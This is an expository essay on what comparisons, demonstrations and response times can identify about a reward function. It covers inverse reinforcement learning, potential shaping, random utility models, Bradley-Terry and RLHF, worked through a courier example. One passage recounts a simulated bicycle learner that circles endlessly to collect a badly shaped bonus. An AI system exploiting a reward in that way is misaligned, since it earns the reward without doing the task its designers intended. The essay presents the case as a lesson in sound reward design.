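# What comparisons and demonstrations can identify about a reward function

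## What it means to identify a reward function

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, with higher numbers for better steps. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, researchers normally start with a reward function and the program learns its behaviour from it. A chess program, for example, receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and has to work out how to play. For many tasks, such as cleaning a table, nobody can write the rule down. Researchers then collect comparisons, in which a person reports which of two options is better, or demonstrations, in which someone who presumably has a reward function acts. They work backwards from these data, searching for a reward function that would produce them.

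Several reward functions usually fit the same set of comparisons or demonstrations. More data removes some of this ambiguity, but the rest remains however much data is collected, because some reward functions imply exactly the same comparisons or exactly the same behaviour. A kind of data identifies a feature of the reward function when every reward function that fits an unlimited amount of that data shares the feature.

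Control theorists and economists studied this question before computer scientists did. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a control law, a fixed rule for steering a system from its measured state, and asked which performance indices would make that law optimal. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and a quadratic cost. In economics, McFadden (1973) worked with random utility models, in which each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. Rust (1987) estimated such a model for an agent who chooses repeatedly and looks ahead, an approach now called dynamic discrete choice. In computer science, Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms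 for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, much as Kalman had sought to do for control laws.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the work of economists and computer scientists as two literatures that began independently and arrived at similar mathematics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two fields' standard models are the same when their scale conventions match. The economist's agent receives a random payoff shock for each action, the computer scientist's agent receives a bonus for varying its actions, and no record of states and actions can distinguish the two. Results about identification therefore carry over from one field to the other, although the fields use different terms.

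### The setting, and a courier

Both fields use the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world governed partly by chance. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the next state is $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The reward function assigns the reward $R(s,a,s')$ to that step. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Some environments have a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and where it receives no further reward.

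A trajectory is a full course of states and actions from a start state, and a fragment is any finite stretch of one. The return of either is its discounted sum of rewards:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value function is the expected return from a state when the agent follows the policy from there on,

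$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_\pi(s,a),$$

and the action value $Q$ inside it is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr].$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Many authors let the reward depend only on the state and the action. In a fixed environment, this is no less general, since replacing $R(s,a,s')$ with its average over next states leaves every policy's expected return unchanged.

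A small example will serve throughout. A courier with $\gamma = 0.9$ stands at the start and can go home directly, for a reward of 2, or go to the shop, for a reward of 0. From the shop there are two ways home, a careful one with reward 3 and a careless one with reward 1. Home is terminal and has value 0. Nothing here is random, so there are three possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Return |
|---|---|
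| Directly home | 2 |
| Shop, then home carefully | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Shop, then home carelessly | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The optimal policy is to visit the shop and then go home carefully. Under this policy, the shop has value 3, and the action values at the start are 2.7 for going to the shop and 2 for going home. The value function is different for a courier who is careful only three times in four. The shop then has value 2.5, and going there from the start has value 2.25, which is still higher than the value of going home.

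### Identification and estimation

Suppose an observer who does not know the rewards watches the courier many times. The courier is soft-optimal, which means it takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes worse ones. At the shop, the two rewards differ by 2, so the courier takes the careful way home on about 88 visits in 100.

Finding that figure of 88 per cent is an estimation problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate the policy by dividing the number of times the agent took each action in a state by the number of visits to that state. If every state keeps recurring, these fractions converge to the true policy. For the courier, the standard error is about 3 percentage points after 100 visits to the shop and about a third of a point after 10,000.

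Inferring the reward from the policy is a separate step, and more visits do not help with it. Rewards of 3 and 1 at the shop produce the 88 per cent, and so do rewards of 0 and −2, because only the gap matters there. After ten million visits the observer would know the gap very precisely but nothing more about the level. For this reason, Cao and colleagues take the policy as perfectly known and ask which rewards could have produced it.

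If unlimited data of some kind cannot determine a feature of the reward function, no better algorithm or larger data set of that kind will determine it without a further assumption. Even when unlimited data would determine a feature, doing so may take far more data than anyone will collect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives results for the infinite-data limit and leaves open how much information data sets of various sizes contain.

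### Potential shaping

The courier's behavior at the shop does not determine the level of the two rewards there, but the observer also sees what the courier does at the start. If both shop rewards fall by 3 and nothing else changes, the trip by the shop returns 0 at best, so the direct way home, still worth 2, becomes optimal and the observer would notice the change. To hide it, one has to add 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward for the earlier step from the start to the shop, which offsets the lower reward on the last step.

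The general form of this manoeuvre is potential shaping, due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, with 0 for terminal states, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. For the courier, take $\Phi(\text{shop}) = 3$ and $\Phi = 0$ at the start and at home:

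| Step | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to home | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2 |
| Start to shop | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| Shop to home, carefully | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = 0 |
| Shop to home, carelessly | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −2 |

The direct trajectory still returns 2. The careful one returns 2.7 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.7, and the careless one returns 2.7 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0.9. Three of the four rewards have changed, but every return is the same as before.

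This is no accident of the numbers. Along a fragment of $n$ steps, shaping adds the following to the return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \dots$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ enters once with a plus and once with a minus, as does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, and so on down the line. The sum telescopes, and only its two ends survive:

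$$G' = G + \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first of the two extra terms vanishes on any full trajectory. If the trajectory runs forever, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero while $\Phi$ stays bounded, because there are finitely many states. If it ends, the terminal state has potential 0. A full trajectory's return therefore changes by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever happens along the way. If the potential at the courier's start had been 1, all three returns would have dropped by 1, to 1, 1.7 and −0.1, with the same order and gaps. Comparisons between fragments can change, because the first term need not vanish. For example, the step to the shop, judged by itself, went from 0 to 2.7.

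Shaping a reward with a potential function $\Phi$ also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Klassen (2016) goes through the proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 result. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal action values gives the corresponding equation for the shaped reward, so the new action values are $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The same shift holds for the action values of any policy, optimal or not. Skalse and colleagues prove the matching shift for soft-optimal agents, whose behavior depends on the gaps between action values as well as the ranking.

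Ng and colleagues had a practical purpose. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learning program, and careless additions backfire. In the example on Klassen's slides, a bicycle loses 1 per move and gains 100 at the goal, without discounting, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 per round trip and can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had run into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around its starting point. If the added reward comes instead from a potential that rises by 3 per state toward the goal, a move back forfeits the 3 that the move forward earned, and the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

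Changes to the reward that can never mislead a learner are useful to a designer, but an observer cannot detect them by watching an optimal agent in that environment, no matter how much of its behavior they see.

In an environment that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward is a special case of shaping, because setting $\Phi$ to $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state adds exactly $c$ to each step. The courier's environment does end, so the constant can change which route is best. Subtracting 1 from each reward changes the returns to 1, 0.8 and −1. The courier should now go straight home, since the trip by the shop takes two steps and incurs the penalty twice. A constant added to every step is different from the constant that one may freely add to utilities in a single choice (their location).

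Ng and colleagues also showed that potential shaping is necessary, in the sense that adding a reward of any other form may change which policies are optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. Designers who want a guarantee across all environments can therefore add only rewards of this form. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer of one environment faces a wider ambiguity. For example, cutting the courier's direct reward from 2 to 0.5 changes the gaps between the returns, which no potential function can do, but the best trajectory stays the same.

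### Which ambiguity matters

Whether the remaining ambiguity does harm depends on what the reward function is used for. Skalse and colleagues built a simple framework around this point.

We can model a source of data as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to the unlimited data it would generate. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer eventually learns $f(R^*)$ and can rule out every reward function that would have generated different data, but cannot distinguish among those that remain. So $f$ sorts reward functions into groups, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ share a group when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. We can describe these groups by the transformations that turn one member into another. The data identify the reward up to a set of transformations $T$ when the reward functions that fit the data are exactly those that a transformation in $T$ can produce from the true one. *Fast Rates for Inverse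 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a theorem of this form for soft-optimal demonstrations in a fixed environment, where $T$ consists of potential shaping together with any change to rewards on steps with probability zero.

Now treat the intended use as a second function, $g$, which takes a reward function and returns whatever one wants to compute from it: a policy, a forecast, a ranking. The data suffice for the use when

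$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In words, reward functions that the data cannot separate must all give the same answer.

Suppose one courier has a direct reward of 2 and a second has a direct reward of 0.5, but they are otherwise identical. If the data are the optimal policy, the couriers fall in the same group, because both visit the shop and go home carefully. These data are enough to imitate them in the same town. They are not enough to predict what the couriers will do if the careful road closes, however long the observer has watched them. The first courier would then compare 2 with 0.9 and go directly home, while the second would compare 0.5 with 0.9 and take the careless road. If the data were the three returns instead, the couriers would fall in separate groups and the observer could predict both choices. The shaped reward from the previous table would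 still be in the first courier's group. This doesn't affect the prediction, but it means the returns can't determine what the step to the shop is worth by itself.

The framework also ranks sources of data by ambiguity. Source A is no more ambiguous than source B if every pair of reward functions that A cannot separate is also a pair that B cannot separate. This is always true when B's data can be computed from A's. For example, one can work out the order of the courier's returns from the returns themselves, and the best trajectory from that order. Each step can merge groups of indistinguishable reward functions but cannot split them, and the gaps between the returns cannot be recovered from their order. Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked, because each separates reward functions that the other does not.

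Applications differ widely in how much ambiguity they tolerate, as two examples from Rawat and Rust show. Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This use stays fairly close to the data. Predicting how Danes would respond to lower car taxes is harder, because the taxes have long been among the highest in the world and have hardly varied, so there is no record of behaviour under low ones. Gillingham and colleagues in 2022 recovered car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and computed what the same buyers would do under others. That use requires more than a reward function that reproduces today's purchases. Cao and colleagues connect this point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy does,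 so a forecast has to rest on whatever underlies those rules.

All of this assumes that $f$ is known. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrators are rarely optimal, and rarely noisy in exactly the way the standard models assume. If the courier sometimes takes the careless road out of tiredness, an observer who assumes soft-optimality will group reward functions by the wrong $f$, and the group that fits the courier's behavior may not contain the true reward function.

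When a group has more than one member, researchers commonly add assumptions until a single reward function remains. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does this explicitly. It first describes every reward function consistent with the observed policy, then imposes a normalisation, an assumption that selects one of them. Skalse and colleagues prefer to report the whole group and let the user check it against the intended use. Their approach seems the safer default, because readers can easily mistake a normalisation for a finding. For example, if an observer sets the reward for the careful way home from the shop to 0, they will recover the shaped rewards, 2.7 for the step to the shop and −2 for carelessness, but no observation of the courier supports those numbers over 0 and 1.

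## Comparisons between single options

Each morning, a depot offers a courier two of three vehicles: a bicycle, a scooter or a van. Each vehicle has a single utility, and the choice has no later steps that would bring in discounting or potential shaping. If the courier always takes the bicycle over the scooter and the scooter over the van, the choices reveal only the order of the three utilities. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 100, 2 and 1.

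People sometimes choose differently when offered the same options again. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) describes an experiment in which Schmidt and Neugebauer gave 24 people the same 28 choices on three consecutive days, and a significant share of the answers changed from one day to another. This inconsistency can help an observer compare differences in utility. Suppose the courier takes the bicycle over the scooter on 60 mornings in 100, and the scooter over the van on 90 in 100. Whether the utility gap between the scooter and the van is larger than the gap between the bicycle and the scooter, and by how much, depends on what one assumes about the noise.

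### Location and scale

In a random utility model, write $u(a)$ for the fixed part of option $a$'s utility and $\varepsilon_a$ for the random part, which varies from one occasion to the next. Then

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Pr\bigl[u(a)+\varepsilon_a > u(b)+\varepsilon_b\bigr] = \Pr\bigl[\varepsilon_b-\varepsilon_a < u(a)-u(b)\bigr] = F\bigl(u(a)-u(b)\bigr).$$

Here $F$, the link function, is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two random parts. It turns a utility difference into a choice probability.

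As with the courier's two rewards at the shop, only the differences between utilities matter, so we can't infer the level, or location, of utility from the choices. We can't infer its scale either, because multiplying every utility and every random part by the same positive number doesn't change which total is largest. A courier with utilities 3, 2 and 1 therefore chooses exactly like one with utilities 30, 20 and 10 and noise ten times as wide. The second courier may care much more about vehicles and pay less attention than the first, but we couldn't tell them apart however many choices we observed.

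Two link functions dominate in practice. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives the logit model:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(a)-u(b))}}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ is large when the noise is narrow, and the data determine only the product $\beta u$. If the random parts are normal, $F$ is the normal distribution function and the model is probit, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. The logit model for pairs is also called Bradley-Terry, and is the usual choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of their answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only reward differences are identifiable in this model, and that one has to either add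 a normalisation or interpret the fitted reward only through the comparisons it implies. Most users also set $\beta = 1$ without comment, which is a further normalisation that measures utility in units of noise.

The observer also needs comparisons that connect all the options, directly or indirectly. In a graph of these comparisons, each option is a dot, and a line joins any two that the courier has chosen between. If the lines connect all the dots, the observer can find the gap between any two options by adding the gaps along a path, and only a single constant remains free. If the graph is in separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant. A courier who has chosen among vehicles and among raincoats, but never between a vehicle and a raincoat, has not revealed how the two groups compare. Connecting $n$ options takes at least $n-1$ pairs. Any pair added after the options are connected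 closes a loop, and loops make it possible to test the link function.

### Testing the link

We treat the courier's two frequencies, 0.6 and 0.9, as exact. Under logit with $\beta = 1$, the utility gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ between bicycle and scooter and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197$ between scooter and van. Probit gives 0.253 and 1.282, in units of the standard deviation of the noise difference. Because the units differ, only the ratios of the gaps can be compared across links. The gap between bicycle and van is the sum of the other two, so each link also predicts how often the courier would take the bicycle over the van. The table adds two less common links, one with very heavy tails (Cauchy) and one that rises in a straight line until the probability reaches 1.

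| Link | Bicycle − scooter | Scooter − van | Ratio | Predicted P(bicycle over van) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.405 | 2.197 | 5.4 | 0.931 |
| Probit | 0.253 | 1.282 | 5.1 | 0.938 |
| Cauchy | 0.325 | 3.078 | 9.5 | 0.909 |
| Linear | 0.100 | 0.400 | 4.0 | 1.000 |

Offering the courier a choice between the bicycle and the van would test the link function. The linear link is ruled out the first time the courier takes the van. Even if the first two frequencies are known exactly, it takes about 600 mornings for the logit and Cauchy predictions to lie two standard errors apart, and about 5,700 for logit and probit. For most purposes, the choice between logit and probit hardly matters when frequencies are in the middle of the range. It matters more near 0 and 1, where a small change in frequency corresponds to a large change in utility. If the courier always chooses the same option from a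 pair, both links imply an infinite utility gap between the two options.

### Where cardinal information comes from

The ratios in the table are cardinal information, meaning information about the sizes of utility differences and not only their signs. Neoclassical economists were mostly ordinalists, who held that utility represents only an order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe the philosopher Patrick Suppes as opposing this view, and single out stochastic choice as one of the topics in his work on cardinal utility. *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, by Suppes and Muriel Winet, starts from judgements about which of two utility differences is larger and gives axioms under which these judgements determine utility up to location and scale.

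Choice frequencies can supply such judgements, if a more lopsided frequency always means a larger gap. Gérard Debreu worked out in 1958 when this is possible. As Ryan sets out the result, two conditions on the choice probabilities are enough for a utility function to exist such that

$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d).$$

The first, the quadruple condition, is that $P(a,b) \ge P(a',b')$ exactly when $P(a,a') \ge P(b,b')$. It must hold if the probabilities depend on differences in $u$, because $u(a)-u(b) \ge u(a')-u(b')$ can be rearranged as $u(a)-u(a') \ge u(b)-u(b')$. The second, solvability, requires a set of options rich enough that if $a$ beats $b$ with probability at least $\pi$ and beats $c$ with probability at most $\pi$, then $a$ beats some option with probability exactly $\pi$. Three vehicles do not satisfy this condition, but a set of lotteries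 can, because their odds can take any value in between.

The two conditions do not specify the shape of the link because an observer can measure the courier's utilities without knowing it. The observer can treat the gap between bicycle and scooter, which produces a frequency of 0.6, as one step, then find a vehicle that the courier passes over for the scooter 60 per cent of the time, another that the courier passes over for that one equally often, and so on down. These steps are all the same size, since equal frequencies mean equal gaps. If the courier chooses the vehicle five steps below the scooter over the van more than half the time, but the vehicle six steps below less than half the time, the gap between scooter and van is between five and six steps. Shorter steps, with frequencies closer to a half, narrow the range as far as the observer likes. The observer can then recover the link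 function too, since the frequency between vehicles two steps apart gives one point on it, and the frequency between vehicles three steps apart gives another.

With only the original three vehicles and an unknown link, the observer can tell that the gap in reward between scooter and van is larger than the gap between bicycle and scooter, but not how much larger. The ratio could be any number above 1, because for each such number some increasing link fits the observed frequencies.

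The cardinal information also rests on the assumption that probabilities depend on differences. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, proves that if the probability may be any function that rises with the first utility and falls with the second, every increasing transformation of utility fits equally well. Bradley-Terry itself shows what this means. One can rewrite the model with weights $w = e^u$ as

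$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{w(a)}{w(a)+w(b)},$$

and the courier's frequencies then give weights of 13.5, 9 and 1. Measured in weights, the two gaps are 4.5 and 8, with a ratio of 1.8 instead of 5.4. No further choice between two vehicles could show which ratio describes how much the courier cares. Users of the model take utility to be the quantity whose differences drive choice, and this is a reasonable convention, but it is a convention.

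Some human evidence supports the difference form. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) offered people bets and treated a bet that a person accepted about half the time as one they were indifferent to, so they could work out utilities without assuming a link. On the remaining bets, people chose the better option more often as the utility difference grew. However, Ryan cites more recent experiments that cast doubt on whether Debreu's form describes people's choices well.

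*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the idea of an unknown link to language models. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and prefers one with a probability that depends on the difference in reward through a completely unknown link. If two reward functions both fit unlimited data of this kind, the differences under one must be an increasing function $m$ of the differences under the other. For any three answers, the difference between the first and third is the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. So $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$, and the only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. The argument needs at least three possible answers and enough variety among them, much as Debreu's result needs a rich set of options.

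The unknown link function can absorb a constant factor in the reward, so the data don't determine the reward's scale. Kallus avoids this problem by using the reward only to find the model with the highest average reward among those within a fixed distance of a reference model. Doubling every reward doesn't change which model that is, so the data suffice for this purpose even though they leave the reward itself ambiguous. If one instead penalized distance from the reference model at a fixed rate, doubling the rewards would justify moving farther from it, so the scale would matter.

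### Noise that differs between pairs

So far, every pair has had the same link. Suppose instead that the noise is still symmetric but its spread can vary from pair to pair. The courier's two utility gaps could then be equal. A logit courier would still choose with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 if the noise were 5.4 times as wide for bicycle versus scooter as for scooter versus van. Any utilities in the right order fit the data with suitable spreads, so the observer can identify only the order, as with the courier who never wavers.

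Spreads do seem to vary. If the depot offered two scooters that were identical except for a scratch on one, almost nobody would take the scratched one, although the difference in utility is tiny. Models with a single link can't account for such cases, as Ryan acknowledges in both papers. Assuming equal spreads can also determine what a researcher concludes. Buschena and Zilberman found in 2000 that a data set supported rivals to expected utility, the standard theory of choice between lotteries, when they assumed equal spreads. When they let the spreads vary, no rival did better than expected utility.

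Without symmetry even the order goes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, restate a result well known to specialists: if the noise may have any distribution with mean zero, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. Their example has a person choose between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The person's attitude to risk fluctuates, and they take the sure payment 60 per cent of the time. Yet the lottery has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, because the person likes it a lot in bold moods and dislikes it only mildly in cautious ones. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would get the preference backwards. (The average itself depends on a choice of scale, since the example sets the utility of the sure payment to 1 in every mood.)

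A middle course gives each option its own spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a Gaussian model in which the reward of an answer has mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, so that the first of two answers wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. They prove that comparisons do not identify the means and spreads, since one can add a constant to every mean, or multiply all means and all spreads by the same positive number, without changing any probability. These are location and scale again. Bradley-Terry seems to escape the second only because its users fix the spread in advance.

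Small sets of options leave more undetermined than the shift and the common factor. Three options have six unknowns, or four without those two, but yield only three choice probabilities. Five options yield ten probabilities for eight remaining unknowns, so larger sets may determine the rest.

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding a second kind of label, which records whether an answer's reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, or anchors, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the normal scores of the two frequencies, $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k) = (r-\tau_k)/s$. These are two equations in two unknowns, and they give

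$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the courier rates a moped at least "acceptable" on 69 per cent of mornings and "good" on 31 per cent, and we set the thresholds for these ratings at 0 and 1. The corresponding z-scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the moped has mean 0.5 and spread 1. A cargo bike with figures of 60 and 40 per cent also has mean 0.5, but its spread is about 2. In a direct choice, the courier would take each half the time, so an observer could not detect the difference in spread from these choices.

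The anchors alone determine everything here, provided that the courier's labels and choices come from the same fluctuating utility. They also set the units, because their values are fixed at 0 and 1 by convention. Fang and colleagues made these labels by taking scores from another reward model or from language models acting as judges and cutting them at two quantiles, rather than by asking people. Their method beat the alternatives on four data sets in which annotators often disagree, but the means and spreads it finds are anchored to those scores, which may reflect a different standard of quality from that of the people who made the comparisons.

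### Response times

People also take longer over some choices than others, and these response times provide information about the noise that the choices alone don't. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the further apart the two totals are on a given occasion, the faster the person chooses. They don't need a formula for how much faster.

Let $v$ be the difference in total utility between bicycle and scooter on a given morning, so that the courier takes the bicycle when $v$ is positive. A choice made within $t$ seconds means that $v$ was far from zero, beyond some distance $z$ that depends on $t$. The share of mornings on which the courier has taken the bicycle by time $t$ is therefore $\Pr(v > z)$, and the share on which the courier has taken the scooter by then is $\Pr(v < -z)$. The average of $v$, which is the utility difference that the observer wants, equals

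$$u(\text{bicycle})-u(\text{scooter}) = \int_0^\infty \bigl[\Pr(v>z)-\Pr(v<-z)\bigr]\,dz.$$

If the bicycle is ahead at every time $t$, the bracket is never negative and the bicycle has at least as high a utility, whatever the shape of the noise.

Suppose the courier makes a fifth of the bicycle choices and a fifth of the scooter choices within the first second. The bicycle then leads by 12 mornings in 100 to 8, and if it keeps its lead at all later times, the courier prefers it. If half of the scooter choices come in the first second instead, the scooter leads by 20 to 12 at that point. The observer then can't conclude that the courier prefers the bicycle, because the scooter mornings may be the ones on which the courier cares most. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any model of this kind with symmetric noise, such as logit or probit, always pass the test in favor of the option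 the courier prefers.

Response times can also let an observer predict choices without knowing the link's shape. Suppose one symmetric link governs every pair, and the observer has seen both the bicycle and the scooter against the van, but never against each other. The observer first finds the time by which the courier has taken the scooter over the van on half of all mornings with that choice. Since symmetric noise exceeds its average half the time, this is how long the courier takes when the noisy difference equals the true gap between scooter and van. The predicted frequency of bicycle over scooter is then the share of bicycle-van mornings on which the courier has taken the bicycle by that same time. Without response times, the observer would need to assume a specific link, such as logit or probit, to make this prediction.

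Much human data supports the assumption that clear choices are fast. Moyer and Landauer found in 1967 that people are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are further apart. In that task, the difference is an objective fact. The evidence for preferences is less direct. In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) had people choose between money now and money later, and inferred their preferences from response times alone. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the group's work shows that response times fall as the estimated utility difference grows. But those utilities came from a logit model, so the result depends on the kind of assumption that response times are supposed to replace. It is better evidence for the general relation than for the claim that the relation holds for noise of any shape.

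*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) derives a simpler formula from a stronger assumption, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for one option or the other accumulates at random until it reaches one of two barriers, each at distance $a$ from the starting point. The reward difference sets the average speed of accumulation. If we score a choice as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, the average score divided by the average response time equals the reward difference divided by $a$. Response times help most when people are nearly unanimous, because the choices then barely vary while the times still do. If $a$ is unknown, the formula leaves the scale of the reward difference undetermined, so a cautious person with strong preferences can give the same ratio as a hasty person with weak ones.

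Outside the laboratory, response times also depend on how fast a person reads and how long the text is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) therefore uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. This order serves as a ranking of comparisons by strength, the type of judgement from which Suppes and Winet derived cardinal utility. In synthetic tests, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. These tests used simulated response times, and Sawarni and colleagues also tested their method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, so it is an open question how well either method would work with real annotators' response times.

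### One free constant for each prompt

Annotators who compare answers from language models nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. In the drawing of dots and lines, each prompt is then a separate piece with its own free constant. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, we can add any function $f(x)$ of the prompt without changing a single comparison:

$$\bigl[r(x,y_1)+f(x)\bigr]-\bigl[r(x,y_2)+f(x)\bigr] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

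With a thousand prompts, a thousand constants are free. This sounds worse than it is. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the best answer to that prompt the same. It also has no effect on a model trained in the usual way, with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The trained model gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to

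$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

and the extra constant multiplies this by $e^{f(x)/\lambda}$ for every answer to the prompt, which drops out when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes advantage of this. It trains the language model on the comparisons directly and never estimates the constants.

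The constants matter to anyone who wants to know whether an answer is good in absolute terms, or which prompts a model handles badly. They can also matter when answers influence what comes next. The level of the shop rewards mattered to the courier because the courier could choose whether to visit the shop. Similarly, a language model's answer to one message in a long conversation affects what the next message will be.

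### Trade-offs across prompts

Training a model often improves its answers to some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27 per cent had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss fell. They argue that comparisons contain no information about which of these trade-offs are worth making, and they prove that no algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can always pick the best available model.

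The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, each giving the better answer to one of them. Suppose two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Since they agree on every comparison, the algorithm receives the same data from both and must return the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

A model's average reward is a sum over prompts, and adding $f(x)$ raises this sum by the same amount for every model, so the free constants do not cause the problem. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models alike exactly when they differ only by a single positive multiplier and an added constant for each prompt. Bradley-Terry leaves these same transformations free when the noise has the same spread for all prompts, so unlimited comparisons would then settle every trade-off.

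This does not apply to the theorem, because its labels are noiseless. Each label records which answer is better and never varies, so the labels give only an order for each prompt. In Whitfill and Slocum's introductory example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and the other makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. With noiseless labels, the second model wins two comparisons to one. With Bradley-Terry noise, annotators would choose the medical fix practically every time and each small improvement only 55 per cent of the time, so their choices would reveal the difference in importance. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that ordinal feedback in general can't identify the best model, since standard training methods assume that labels are noisy and get their cardinal information from the noise.

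Whitfill and Slocum give several reasons, some stronger than others, to doubt that this noise measures importance. They point out that people will nearly always choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, just as they will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, although the stakes are very different. This is a serious problem, and the same one as in the scratched scooter example. Choice frequencies measure how easily people can tell which option is better, and a trivial difference may be easy to see. Response times would probably not help, since people spot a spelling mistake quickly.

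They also note that real data sets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is too few to calculate a frequency. This is more a problem of estimation than of identification, because a reward model pools similar pairs. They also collected cardinal judgements and found that their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This is weak evidence at best, because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise around the reward gap of each pair and implies nothing about how the gaps are distributed across pairs.
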